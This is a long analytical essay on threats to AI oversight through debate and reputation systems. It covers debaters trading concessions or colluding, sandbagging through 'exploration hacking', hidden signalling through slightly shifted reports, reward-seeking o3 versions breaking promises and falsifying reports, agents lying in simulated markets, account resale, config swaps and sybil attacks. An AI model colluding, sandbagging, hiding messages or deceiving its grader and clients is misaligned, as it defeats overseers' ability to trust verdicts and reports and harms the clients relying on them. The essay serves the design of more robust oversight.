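| | First debate | Second debate | Total points | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each exposes the other's error | B wins | A wins | 0 each | −5 + 1 = −4 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
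| Each keeps quiet | A wins | B wins | 0 each | 5 − 1 = 4 | −1 + 5 = 4 |

Each system ends up 8 better off by keeping quiet. Both verdicts are false, but each system has one win and one loss, so its record looks the same as if it had been honest.

Such a swap works whenever A cares more about the first debate than the second and B the reverse. It fails if they agree on which matters more. If a point were worth 5 to both in the first debate and 1 to both in the second, A would gain 8 from the swap and B would lose 8.

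Irving and colleagues considered systems that remember earlier debates. They concluded that memory doesn't change the best way to play, because in a repeated zero-sum game a player does at least as well by treating each debate separately. That holds if the payoffs, as the systems themselves value them, add up to zero, but in the table they don't. A swap still needs some trust, since the system that concedes first may get nothing in return, but systems that expect to meet again have a reason to keep their word.

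Outside value can also spoil a verdict when nobody makes a deal. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, models systems that take turns answering a question with two possible answers, each hearing the earlier answers. The human must choose among the answers given, and there is no debate if all the systems agree. Each system wants the human to pick its answer but also very slightly prefers the human to be wrong. The true answer is a little easier to argue for. In this model, all the systems tell the truth if there is an even number of them, and all give the false answer if the number is odd.

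The case of three systems shows why. If the first two disagree, the third decides which answer wins, and it will share the win with one other system either way. It therefore follows its slight preference for the false answer. The second system foresees this and gives the false answer, and so does the first. With only two systems, the true answer wins if they disagree, so a system gains nothing by lying. The model assumes that systems calculate perfectly, which no real system does, but even an arbitrarily small preference can change the verdict.

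### What the safety case takes for granted

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company would train the agent through debate and keep training it while it works.

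Their argument needs human judgements that are reliable enough and debaters that don't deliberately underperform in training. A debater might, for instance, never try a certain counterargument, so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking* and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. A debater that accepts payment for silence would behave in much the same way, but with a different motive. One check they suggest is to freeze A and keep training B. They intend this as a test of A, but an overseer could also use it to check B. If B quickly starts to win, it may have been holding back objections.

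The safety case also assumes that training has brought the two debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could get more reward by changing only its own policy. A bribe changes both policies at once and adds a payment outside the rewards that define the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues do discuss some forms of collusion. A model that stands in for human judges might misrepresent their views to help the system being trained, and separate copies of the agent might coordinate because they share the same underlying model.

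They tolerate some errors because they restrict the agent to work where a few bad actions can't cause a disaster. They already treat each remaining error as the worst possible, so bribery would damage their argument only by making errors more frequent. They don't consider the argument strong with current techniques.

### Winning for someone else

Buhl and colleagues note that debate might miss statements that are true but subtly misleading. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, turn this into a formal result. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It proves this true claim with evidence it chose that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also picks up the hint about maintenance.

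They call it *task-admissible latent optimisation* when a debater keeps its chance of winning at an acceptable level and uses its remaining freedom to pursue a second objective. They write the debater's overall aim as Φ + λΨ, where Φ is success in the debate, Ψ is success in the second objective and λ is the weight on the second. An outside payment could supply that weight.

Holland and colleagues tested the idea mathematically on an older debate protocol, in which A reports a probability at each step of a long computation and B can challenge any report. A shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on the hidden fact it wants to reveal. If the shift is small enough, B can't distinguish it from ordinary sampling error, and A's chance of winning stays within 3 percentage points of its chance under honest reporting. The information revealed grows with the number of steps and with the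 square of the shift. Even for the least sensitive computations they cover, the safe shift is below 1 in 2,400, so A would need on the order of millions of steps to reveal most of what it knows.

The seller gives up very little by providing this kind of service. A debater who throws a debate loses 2 points, but one who lowers its chance of winning by 3 percentage points loses only 0.06 points on average. The same freedom might also help two debaters negotiate, because B sees all of A's reports and could read a message in them.

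As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose letting B challenge a persistent drift across a run of recent steps as well as a single bad report. An honest A would still win at least 60% of debates in which its claim is true, while an A whose shifts were large enough to detect would win fewer than 1%. A longer run exposes smaller shifts but gives the judge more to check. They point out that simply paying A for accurate reports might not be enough, because the gains from the second objective could outweigh the payment.

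### Whether a model can be bribed

Much of this has a good answer, at least when debate is used as a training method. A verdict in training only adjusts the model, so the model gets no points to spend or transfer. If B keeps quiet and loses, the update makes silence less likely, whatever A offered in return. Over many debates, this should gradually remove any habit of conceding, provided that B sometimes exposes an error and is rewarded for it.

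The debaters may also be copies of one model, which Irving and colleagues suggest as a way to keep them evenly matched. Copies would differ little in how much they value a point, which makes it hard to strike a deal that depends on such a difference. But copies might share an outside goal, and then they wouldn't need to pay each other. If both value a false verdict at 3 and a point at 1, B loses 2 by keeping quiet and gains 3, so it keeps quiet without payment. For this to happen, training would have to produce a model with such a goal, and the goal would have to survive updates that punish silence.

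The inequality also assumes that points matter to the debaters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2026) offers some evidence on this, with details in a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. A model that acts to please its grader is hard to tell from one that acts as its developers intend, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

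The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy with those preferences swapped. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by using a tool they had explicitly promised a supervisor not to use.

The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single training run, which included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time in the same two conditions. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

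Højmark and colleagues also checked whether the late version was simply better at absorbing the documents. They used neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set other authorities against each other. The grader's influence grew during training, but the balance between users and OpenAI's leadership changed comparatively little. In another model, which had learned through training to cheat on its tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, against 33 in the original model. However, the o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

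So some models act as if a score matters to them, even against their developers' wishes. In a debate with a competent judge, that should make B harder to bribe, because a B that cares strongly about winning will demand more to lose. The experiment didn't offer the models anything in exchange for a lower score, so it doesn't show what they would accept. It also doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that uses reward to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. A buyer could tempt the first kind only with more reward, but could tempt the second with anything that served its aim.

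Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as a model that wants a high reward in the current episode, meaning the task it is being scored on now. Such a model wouldn't value a concession in a later debate, so it wouldn't agree to trade concessions unless both debates fell within one episode. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that a wish for reward may take little to satisfy, and that developers could gain by satisfying it. A rival debater would find it harder to satisfy that wish, because it doesn't normally control the grader.

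A rival might do better to deceive the model than to pay it. The late version of o3 went from 9% to 87% without any payment, only because its beliefs about the grader were different. Someone who could convince B that the judge rewards silence would get B's silence without paying. But Højmark and colleagues had to instil those beliefs through further training, partly because models tend to distrust such claims in a prompt, and an opponent in a debate can usually offer only text.

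The argument that training will discourage a model from conceding debates is much weaker once the model is finished and an owner is using it. A vendor can then sell a concession by adding one line to its system's instructions, and if the model is no longer being trained, losing that debate won't make it less likely to concede the next one.

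## Buying an account with a good record

A vendor who wants favourable verdicts can pay for each one or buy an account that an overseer already trusts. Economists studied this kind of sale long before AI agents had accounts, because owners often sell a firm together with its name, and customers may not notice.

### Why good names are for sale

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a market in which a firm's only asset is its name, which sums up its reputation. Firms differ in quality, and clients cannot see when a name is sold. Tadelis proved that names will be traded in such a market, whether it lasts for a fixed number of periods or forever.

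Suppose, for example, that half of all code reviewers are good and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half are bad and never succeed. A success is worth 1 to a client. Clients pay in advance and compete for reviewers, so a reviewer's fee equals the chance of success that clients expect from its record. A reviewer that fails can take a new name at no cost. After the first period, half of the reviewers retire and newcomers replace them, while the rest stay for a second period.

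If nobody sold a name, every successful name in the second period would belong to a good reviewer and earn a fee of 0.80. The new names would belong to newcomers and to reviewers who had failed. Only 37.5% of these would be good, so a new name would earn 0.30. A retiring reviewer would have no more use for a successful name, but a newcomer could earn 0.50 more with it than with a new one, because clients wouldn't see the sale. Both sides would gain by trading, so a market without trade can't last.

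Clients can't spot a particular sale, but they know that names are for sale, so they pay less. If good and bad newcomers buy successful names in equal numbers, bad reviewers end up with a quarter of them. A successful name then earns 0.60 and a new one 0.27, so the successful name sells for the difference, 0.33.

### Why bad agents buy good names

Tadelis proved that there is no equilibrium in which only good types buy good names. An overseer therefore can't assume that good agents will outbid bad ones for a good name, or that an agent that bought one is good.

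Suppose there were one, and suppose a newcomer works for two periods and can buy a name only at the start. Clients would be sure that anyone with a success on its record was good, even after a later failure, because good reviewers sometimes fail too. A bought name would therefore earn 0.80 in both periods, however badly its owner worked.

If a new name earns 0.30, a bad reviewer gains 0.50 in each of two periods by buying a successful one, or 1.00 in total. A good reviewer also gains 0.50 in the first period, but it has an 80% chance of earning a successful name by the second, so buying adds only 0.10 on average in that period, or 0.60 in total. Bad reviewers would therefore outbid good ones, and the supposed equilibrium cannot hold.

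The advantage shrinks as more bad agents buy, because clients become suspicious and a failure then damages a name more. Names therefore still carry some information. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. *Trading in Names under Moral Hazard* (Filipovich, 2002) describes a related result by Mailath and Samuelson, in which good buyers tend to choose moderately good names that they can improve, while bad buyers prefer very good names because these are hard to ruin. A scheme that watches its highest-rated agents least would therefore tend to watch these bad buyers least.

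Good buyers can outbid bad ones if customers see the sale and judge the new owner. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, modelled the sale of doctors' practices in Germany, where patients notice when a new doctor takes over. Privately insured patients bring in more money but are more willing to leave. A bad doctor who buys a practice full of them loses many after one period, while a good doctor keeps them, so good doctors bid more for such practices. This depends on patients finding out quickly how good their doctor is, and an overseer that only reads old ratings cannot find out how good an account's new owner is.

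### A reason to behave well until the end

Selling names can also do some good, because an agent about to leave a market has little reason to protect its reputation unless it can sell its name. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) examines this by replacing the bad agents with opportunistic ones, who can succeed with effort but would rather not make it.

In the reviewer example, suppose an opportunistic reviewer that makes effort e succeeds with probability 0.8e, at a cost of 0.4e². If names can't be sold, opportunistic reviewers who will work again succeed about 24% of the time, because a success raises their next fee. Those about to retire make no effort and never succeed. If names can be sold, and good and opportunistic newcomers are equally likely to buy them, the younger and retiring opportunistic reviewers both succeed about 19% of the time. The younger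 ones try a little less, because a good record is worth less once some of its holders have bought it. But the retiring ones now make an effort, because they can sell a good record. The average success rate of opportunistic reviewers therefore rises from 12% to 19%.

Tadelis calls such incentives "ageless", because young and old agents have equally strong reasons to work. They depend on clients not seeing the sales. If clients could see them, they would stop paying extra for a bought name, and retiring agents would again have no reason to work. Tadelis therefore concludes that making sales visible can leave society worse off. These incentives help an overseer most when a controller plans to leave the platform and would otherwise let the quality of its agent's work fall.

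### When trade makes cheating worse

Filipovich examined several markets and found that trade in names improved outcomes in none of them and worsened outcomes in some. Sellers in this model work for at most two periods. Some always provide good quality and the rest cheat whenever it is profitable, so a single act of cheating reveals a seller as an opportunist.

Suppose honest work costs 3 more than cheating. A retiring opportunist will work honestly only if it can then sell its name for at least 3. If all the young sellers work honestly, a clean record doesn't distinguish anyone, so nobody will pay for it. If some young opportunists cheat, a clean record can't be worth more than 3 to them in the next period, or they would have kept theirs clean. A newcomer will pay even less, because it can start work under a new name for free. Either way, the retiring seller gets less than 3 for its name,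 so it cheats.

Trade can also lead more young sellers to cheat. Suppose a quarter of sellers are always honest and the rest are opportunists, who when young do equally well by cheating or working honestly if clients see a 40% chance that a seller with a clean record is always honest. By Filipovich's formulas, 37.5% of young sellers cheat if names can't be sold, and about 47% if they can. Retiring honest sellers sell their clean records to newcomers of both kinds, which makes a clean record less informative. More young sellers then have to lose their clean records before one is worth keeping.

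The two models differ mainly in what happens to an agent with a bad record. In Tadelis's model, the agent can take a new name for free, so a young agent loses exactly as much from a failure as a retiring agent would lose on the sale of its name. Both therefore have the same reason to work. In Filipovich's main model, a young seller who cheats keeps the bad record and loses its next period's business. That loss is larger than what a retiring seller can get for its name, so the threat of a bad record keeps young sellers honest but is too weak to deter retiring sellers from cheating.

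The models also differ in how they treat effort. Tadelis's agents can work a little harder for a small reward, while Filipovich's either cheat or don't. Filipovich suggests that the results are more extreme probably because the choice is all-or-nothing and cheating exposes the seller. Routine review work by AI agents looks more like Tadelis's model, since honest reviewers miss faults and new accounts are often cheap. Deciding whether to steal a client's money is closer to Filipovich's model.

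### Cashing in a reputation

In both models, clients hand over only a fee. Agents that handle other people's money or data can do more damage, and clients entrust more to those with a good reputation, which gives them more to steal. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli analyse an agent's choice between honest work and a single large betrayal.

They divide reputation into its level, F, which measures how good the ratings are, and its maturity, M, which measures how much recent evidence supports them. Both range from 0 to 1, and together they determine v, the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent. The same increase in level attracts more business when maturity is higher. If v is the square root of F × M, for example, an agent with a level of 0.9 gets a volume of 0.3 when its maturity is 0.1 and 0.9 when its maturity is 0.9. This is one reason to buy an old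 account instead of opening a new one and collecting a few perfect ratings.

An honest agent earns a fee on its volume and pays for the effort it puts in. An agent that cashes in takes part of what clients have entrusted to it, forfeits any stake, and pays to restart. Leaving aside the cost of effort, cashing in pays more than honest work in the current period if

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
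|---|---|---|
| θ | Share of the volume that the agent can steal | 0.5 |
| f | Fee for honest work, per unit of volume | 0.05 |
| κS | Stake that the agent must deposit, per unit of volume | 0 or 0.4 |
| a | What an honest agent gives up per unit of stake, because it can't use the money elsewhere | 0.05 |
| v | Volume of business | 1 |
| κR | Fixed cost of restarting after the betrayal | 0.1 |

Without a stake, the agent gains 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 by cashing in. With a stake of 0.4, the term in brackets falls to 0.45 − 0.38 = 0.07, and cashing in leaves the agent 0.03 worse off. The smallest stake that removes the gain is about 0.37. These figures slightly understate the gain from cashing in, because the agent also saves the effort of honest work. If that effort is worth more than 0.03 to the agent, even a stake of 0.4 is too low for a single period.

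A better reputation can increase an agent's temptation to steal. With a volume of only 0.2 and no stake, an agent would lose 0.01 by cashing in its reputation, so it might work honestly while its reputation is small and steal once it has grown.

The full model also includes future income, which an agent puts at risk by stealing. Suppose the agent values each period's income at 95% of the previous period's. Ignoring effort, a volume of 1 earns honest fees worth 1.00 over its lifetime. If the agent steals, it has 0.40 left after paying to restart. If it then earns nothing until it is back at full volume ten periods later, its future fees are worth about 0.60 today, and it roughly breaks even. Stealing is profitable if the agent can recover faster than that. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli also show that, other things being equal, stealing becomes more attractive if the agent can keep more of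 its record afterwards.

Stakes reduce the profit from honest work as well as from theft. In the example, a stake of 0.4 costs an honest agent 0.02 per period, which is two fifths of its fee, and the lifetime value of its honest work falls from 1.00 to 0.60. *Tempting the Agent* suggests that a platform could pay interest on the stake to reduce this cost.

### A replacement puts a ceiling on the punishment

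Filipovich also considers sellers who cheat, buy a clean name and carry on, which the paper calls erasing one's tracks. Together with the model of cashing in, this strategy suggests a limit on reputational punishment. The limit described below is an inference from the two papers, and neither states it in this form.

If an agent can buy an account that is just as good as its old one, losing its reputation can't cost it more than the price of the replacement. It doesn't have to wait ten periods to recover. In the next period it has the same volume of business as if it had been honest, so its future income no longer depends on whether it stole. The one-period condition then decides the matter, with the full cost of the replacement, p, in place of κR:

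[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − p > 0.

With the same numbers and no stake, stealing is profitable whenever a replacement account costs less than 0.45. Without a market for accounts, the threat of losing 1.00 in lifetime fees could have kept the agent honest. With a stake of 0.4, stealing is profitable only if a replacement costs less than 0.07. The stake helps because the agent loses it whether or not it buys another account.

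The ceiling makes a difference only if accounts sell for less than the income they would bring the cheater. An honest owner who expects to earn 1.00 from an account won't sell it for 0.45, but an owner about to leave might, and so might someone who built the record cheaply with sybil accounts. In Tadelis's model, a name costs exactly as much as the extra income it brings, so buying a replacement doesn't soften the punishment. Filipovich points out that cheaters would also drive up prices by competing for clean accounts. An overseer can use the going price to estimate the most that an agent can lose through its reputation alone.

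Under the same numbers, a buyer who plans to steal at once and leave can pay up to 0.50 for an account. An honest buyer earns 0.05 per period, so the thief will outbid any honest buyer who expects to stay for fewer than ten periods. If the buyer must deposit a stake of 0.4, the thief can pay only up to 0.10. The honest buyer then earns 0.03 per period and needs to stay for four periods to match that price.

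### The same account with a different agent

An AI agent can be replaced without a sale and without anyone noticing, which is harder to do with a human professional. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) points out that an agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and a memory, and that its controller can change any of them while the account keeps its name and ratings. The paper calls this *config-swap laundering*. For example, a controller could earn a high rating with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. This affects clients in the same way as Tadelis's hidden sales, but there is no buyer and no payment to trace.

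They describe two other ways a controller can separate conduct from its consequences. It can abandon an account with a bad record and open a new one, as in Tadelis's model. It can also copy a trusted agent by recording how it answers questions, then run an altered version under another account and benefit from its resemblance to the original.

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation can't govern language-model agents because it needs someone who persists, remembers and suffers from a bad rating. An agent told that it has been punished may write an apology, but its parameters don't change while it is in use, and its controller can erase whatever it has stored about the punishment. They would instead use rules to restrict and monitor agents while the agents act.

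They argue convincingly that a record may not predict what an agent will do next, but less convincingly that reputation can't deter misconduct. A restaurant owner who replaces the cook still loses money if the food gets worse. Similarly, a bad rating can influence a controller who chooses the model and collects the fees, even if the model remembers nothing. But this works only if the controller expects to keep the account and would find it costly to replace, and a market for accounts weakens both conditions.

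Selling an account is technically simple on ERC-8004, where the feedback stays with a transferable token. Under Ethereum's specification, the token's owner can change the registration file, which contains the addresses where clients send their requests. A buyer can therefore direct the old account's clients to different software. The specification's list of possible uses includes marketplaces where people can "browse, transfer, and manage agents".

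Transfers on a public blockchain are visible, so a client could check whether an agent has changed hands. But a transfer alone is poor evidence of a sale, because many transfers come from platforms that register agents for their users. Xiong and colleagues found that an account linked to the platform Nookplot had registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Another platform's account had transferred 125 of its 194 agents to 40 addresses. Most agents also had little reputation to sell, since only about a fifth of the 173,473 registered by mid-May 2026 had received any feedback.

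A seller can also hand over control of an agent without transferring its token, by giving the buyer the secret key that controls it, but the buyer then has to trust the seller not to keep a copy. The draft standard *ERC-8217* (Makeig, 2026) would make a less risky method routine by tying an agent to another token, such as a collectible character, so that whoever owns the character controls the agent. Selling the character wouldn't change the agent's own ownership record, so a client would have to look up the link and then trace the character's sales. Hu and colleagues argue that even a token that can't be transferred wouldn't solve the problem, because the controller could still replace the software behind it.

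### Do language-model sellers respond to a lost reputation?

A simulation in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, by Yang and colleagues, offers some evidence on whether agents change their behaviour when their reputation suffers. Thirty language-model merchants sold products from real brands' catalogues over six rounds. Each merchant saw some of a product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. Invented features attracted buyers but also led to complaints. The platform lowered a merchant's rating based on complaints alone, and a lower rating reduced the merchant's sales.

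The penalty applied only to complaints above the low level that even an honest merchant would receive. For the same complaints, it was about 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect rating as for one with a rating near zero, because buyers check trusted sellers less. In a related test, honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, but only 91% under a strong flat penalty.

Yang and colleagues compared four versions of the market:

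- Merchants could lie without any effect on their ratings.
- Lying was still free, but merchants received a general note asking them to reflect.
- Lying lowered their ratings, and they received the same kind of general note.
- Lying lowered their ratings, and after each fall a note reminded them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have hurt them. It didn't mention honesty.

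The researchers ran the simulation with four models from 2024 and 2025, using thirty different draws of the market. The general note had almost no effect on how much the merchants invented, with or without the penalty. The specific note reduced false claims when the merchants kept it in memory. Compared with the general note and no penalty, the share of added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, the two open models that had lied most. It fell by 17 and 34 points for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Without the memory, merchants started lying again once their ratings recovered.

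Yang and colleagues interpret the change as self-interest, since merchants lied when there was no penalty and lied less when it lost them sales. But the penalty alone barely changed their behaviour, and the note that worked included instructions on what to pay attention to. When the note appeared in every round, merchants also became more honest in the market where lying had no penalty, so its wording probably accounts for some of the effect. The experiment shows that a controller can get these models to respond to a lost reputation, but not that they do so on their own.

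The merchants also could not switch accounts. The researchers leave collusion and reputations that span several platforms to later work. On an open marketplace, each seller's controller would decide whether to add the reminder. A controller who could replace a damaged account cheaply would have little reason to add it, especially if lying brought in more sales.

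## Manufacturing reputation with many accounts

A cheater who needs a new account with a good record can make one instead of buying it, by opening several accounts, having them praise one another and using whichever ends up with the best rating. This also limits the price of bought accounts, since nobody will pay much more for a reputation than it costs to manufacture one that looks the same. In the last section's example, stealing from clients was profitable without a stake whenever a replacement account cost less than 0.45. If a cheater can make replacements for a few cents, the threat of losing an account does little to deter theft.

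### How one controller becomes a crowd

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is the standard account of the problem. It concerns networks that store copies of a file on several computers in case one of them is hostile. The copies offer no protection if a single owner controls all the computers. A panel of AI reviewers has the same weakness, because five reviews amount to only one opinion if the same party controls all five reviewers.

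Douceur asked how a member of such a network could tell, without help from a trusted authority, that two accounts belong to different owners. The only direct way is to set a task that one owner couldn't do for both, such as solving two hard computing puzzles within the same minute. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an owner with ten times that member's computing power can pass as ten members. If the accounts take the test at different times, one computer can pass it for any number of accounts.

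A controller can still create many accounts when existing members have to vouch for newcomers. If a network accepts any account that three existing accounts vouch for, a controller that gets three accounts in can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. It may not need three accounts to start. If 30 honest members test newcomers at different times, a controller with enough resources for one account can show a different name to each of ten groups of three. Each group vouches for the name it tested, and the network accepts all ten.

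Douceur concluded that sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under conditions that no large network can meet. All members would need nearly equal resources, they would have to test everyone at the same moment, and each account would need to be vouched for by more members than there are bad ones. A company that checks its own agents can act as the authority because it has a list of the accounts it created, but an open marketplace has no such list.

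### The price of a new name

Accounts that are easy to create also let people escape a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions a woman who invented a story to win sympathy in an online group for people with eating disorders. When the group found out, she moved to other groups and told them new stories.

Their model matches players at random in each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. When players can't change their names, they can sustain cooperation by punishing known cheats in the next round. When they can change names freely, a player can cheat, take a new name and be treated well as a newcomer.

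The players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly. Suppose established players cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it for a round. A player who cheats earns 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. If it then takes a new name and meets an established player in the next round, it loses 1 instead of earning 1, a difference of 2. Cheating therefore gains the player nothing overall if it has at least an even chance of still being in the game for that round.

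These dues apply to honest newcomers too, which is wasteful. Friedman and Resnick proved that a large group can't avoid this waste if names are free and there are a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, because no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation. In theory, everyone could trust newcomers and agree to stop cooperating for good after the first act of cheating, but then a single typing error would end all cooperation.

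They discuss two ways to let newcomers be trusted. One is an entry fee, which makes new names expensive but also keeps out people who would gain little from joining. The other is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*, a pseudonym that a certifying body issues only once to each person in each setting, using encryption so that the pseudonym doesn't reveal who the person is. For AI agents, the body would have to issue identifiers to controllers, since a controller can create as many agents as it wants. A controller could still sell its identifier, but could never get another for the same setting.

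### Making a record to sell

Dues work only if newcomers can't satisfy them with ratings from their own accounts. Suppose a marketplace restricts new agents until they have 20 positive ratings. A controller with 21 accounts can have each account rate all the others once, which gives every account its 20 ratings without any real work. Xiong and colleagues measured a typical fee of about a quarter of a cent on one blockchain. At that fee per rating, the 420 ratings required would cost a little over a dollar.

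The controller can now use one account and sell the other 20, or keep them all and charge for their praise. In Tadelis's market for names, the buyer of a successful name might do bad work, but someone had at least earned the success. A manufactured record doesn't show that anyone did good work. If customers can't tell manufactured records from earned ones, honest sellers also get less for theirs.

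### Why copying defeats a neutral formula

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no formula in a large class, which they call symmetric, can prevent manipulation by accounts that mostly rate one another. As the computer scientist Traupman explains, a reputation system is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves their reputations unchanged. Such a formula depends only on who rated whom and how highly. The average rating and the number of positive ratings are both symmetric.

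A symmetric formula fails because an attacker can copy the pattern of ratings. Suppose a market has 100 agents and the attacker's is ranked 60th. The attacker opens 100 new accounts and has them repeat every rating in the real market among themselves. One of these accounts is an exact copy of the top-ranked agent. A symmetric formula must give the copy and the original the same reputation, so the attacker owns an account that ties for first place.

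The overseer can defend against this by measuring trust from a chosen starting point instead of treating all agents alike. It begins with agents it has its own reasons to trust, then counts only the trust that reaches others through them. An attacker can still copy the whole market, but the copy earns no trust because the overseer has no link to it. Cheng and Friedman describe a family of formulas that measure trust this way, based on paths and flows through the network, and give conditions under which the formulas resist sybil accounts.

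Those conditions may not be enough in every system. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) studied networks such as file-sharing systems, where members do work for one another and can use fake accounts to report work that never took place. They propose stronger requirements for resisting the most profitable attacks.

### A small network with a limit

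Suppose an overseer trusts agent A with up to $30 and agent C with up to $15. The overseer has never dealt with agent B, so it relies on A and C, which have each dealt with B and trust it with up to $10. Each link can carry trust only up to its limit, so at most $10 can reach B through A and $10 through C, for a total of $20.

B is dishonest. Its controller opens four more accounts and has them declare $1,000 of trust in one another. This doesn't help, because all trust from the overseer still has to pass through the two $10 links. The links from the honest agents to the dishonest ones form a *cut*, and its total capacity limits how much trust can get through, so the limit would still be $20 if B's controller opened 10,000 accounts.

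An overseer that scores each account separately can end up risking more than $20 on B's controller. B and its four fake accounts can each receive a flow of $20, so each looks trustworthy up to $20. An overseer that paid all five of them $20 would risk $100. The fake accounts don't raise the best score that B's controller can get, but they let five accounts have that score instead of one. To keep the total risk at $20, the overseer must treat trust as used up while a payment depends on it.

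The limit, which fake accounts alone can't raise, also depends on A and C staying honest. If the attacker who controls B buys A's account, the overseer's $30 link leads straight to the attacker, who can then reach $40, including the $10 through C. A could produce the same result without selling its account, by taking a fee to declare $30 of trust in B.

### From a trust limit to a payment limit

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) turns this idea into a rule for payments between AI agents. It builds on Bazaar, an earlier system for online marketplaces. A program on a blockchain records who trusts whom and allows a payment only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller.

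In the example, suppose the overseer wants to pay B $15. AgentValve finds $10 of trust through A and $5 through C, sends the money and reserves that trust. If the overseer then tries to pay one of B's other accounts $10, AgentValve refuses, because only $5 of trust is left. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

- If the overseer is satisfied, the reserved trust becomes available again and the overseer gets a new direct link to B worth $15.
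- If it gives a neutral report, or none before the deadline, the reserved trust becomes available again but there is no new link.
- If it reports a failure, the $15 of trust disappears for good, and B's accounts can take at most another $5.

A new seller has no links, so it pays a non-refundable fee to get its first one. A $5 fee buys $5 of trust from one of several designated accounts, which everyone has to assume are honest. Splitting the fee among ten fake accounts buys no more trust in total. Friedman and Resnick described this kind of entry fee, and the designated accounts are a modest version of the authority that Douceur thought necessary.

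The rule creates a new risk that a malicious buyer will destroy trust between honest agents by reporting failures that never happened. Zhang and colleagues proved that if no path has more than H links, each dollar the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of this trust. In a worst-case network they built with a 16-link path, the damage was exactly $15 per dollar paid.

For a realistic test, they collected records of payments between the owners of agents registered under ERC-8004, the public standard for agent identities and ratings, on Ethereum from 29 January to 2 August 2026. They assumed every payment left the buyer satisfied, which gave a network of 1,055 owners and 1,628 links. They then marked five regions of this network as dishonest and added up to 10,000 fake accounts to each. The amount at risk stayed within the original limit. Under two simpler rules,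 which set payment limits by counting positive ratings or adding up past sales, 10,000 fake accounts put 10,000 times as much at risk.

That comparison adds little to the proof, because the researchers set up the simpler rules to give each fake account the full limit. Their tests with honest buyers are more informative. They tried 100 payments of no more than about $12 each in the Ethereum network, between owners who were connected by some path. In 44 cases, there wasn't enough trust along all the paths combined. AgentValve allowed 50 of the payments with up to eight paths of ten links each, and only 13 with a single path of two links. In artificial networks with more connections, the looser setting allowed all or nearly all payments. The fee for a payment over a single direct link was about $0.04 to $0.21.

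So in the 2026 agent market, AgentValve would have blocked half of these small honest payments. It would do better with repeat customers, who made 87% of the payments in the data, because a satisfied buyer gets a direct link to the seller.

The limit applies to what honest agents can lose at any one moment, and Zhang and colleagues point out that losses can add up over time. A dishonest seller can do good work for a while, collect new links and then cheat on a larger scale. It can also cheat repeatedly if buyers don't notice in time, because the trust becomes available again when no one reports the cheating. This is a serious weakness for AI oversight, where a client often can't tell whether a reviewer read the code carefully. Refunds are also a problem because they return the money but leave the trust that the payment created. A buyer could pay a seller $100, report satisfaction and privately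 get the money back, leaving the seller with a $100 link for little more than the fees.

### Ratings on three blockchains

Xiong and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much reputation people manufacture. They collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating up to 13 May 2026, starting from its launch on Ethereum and from 3 February on BNB Smart Chain and Base. Their data cover 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

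| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving an agent past a threshold of 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
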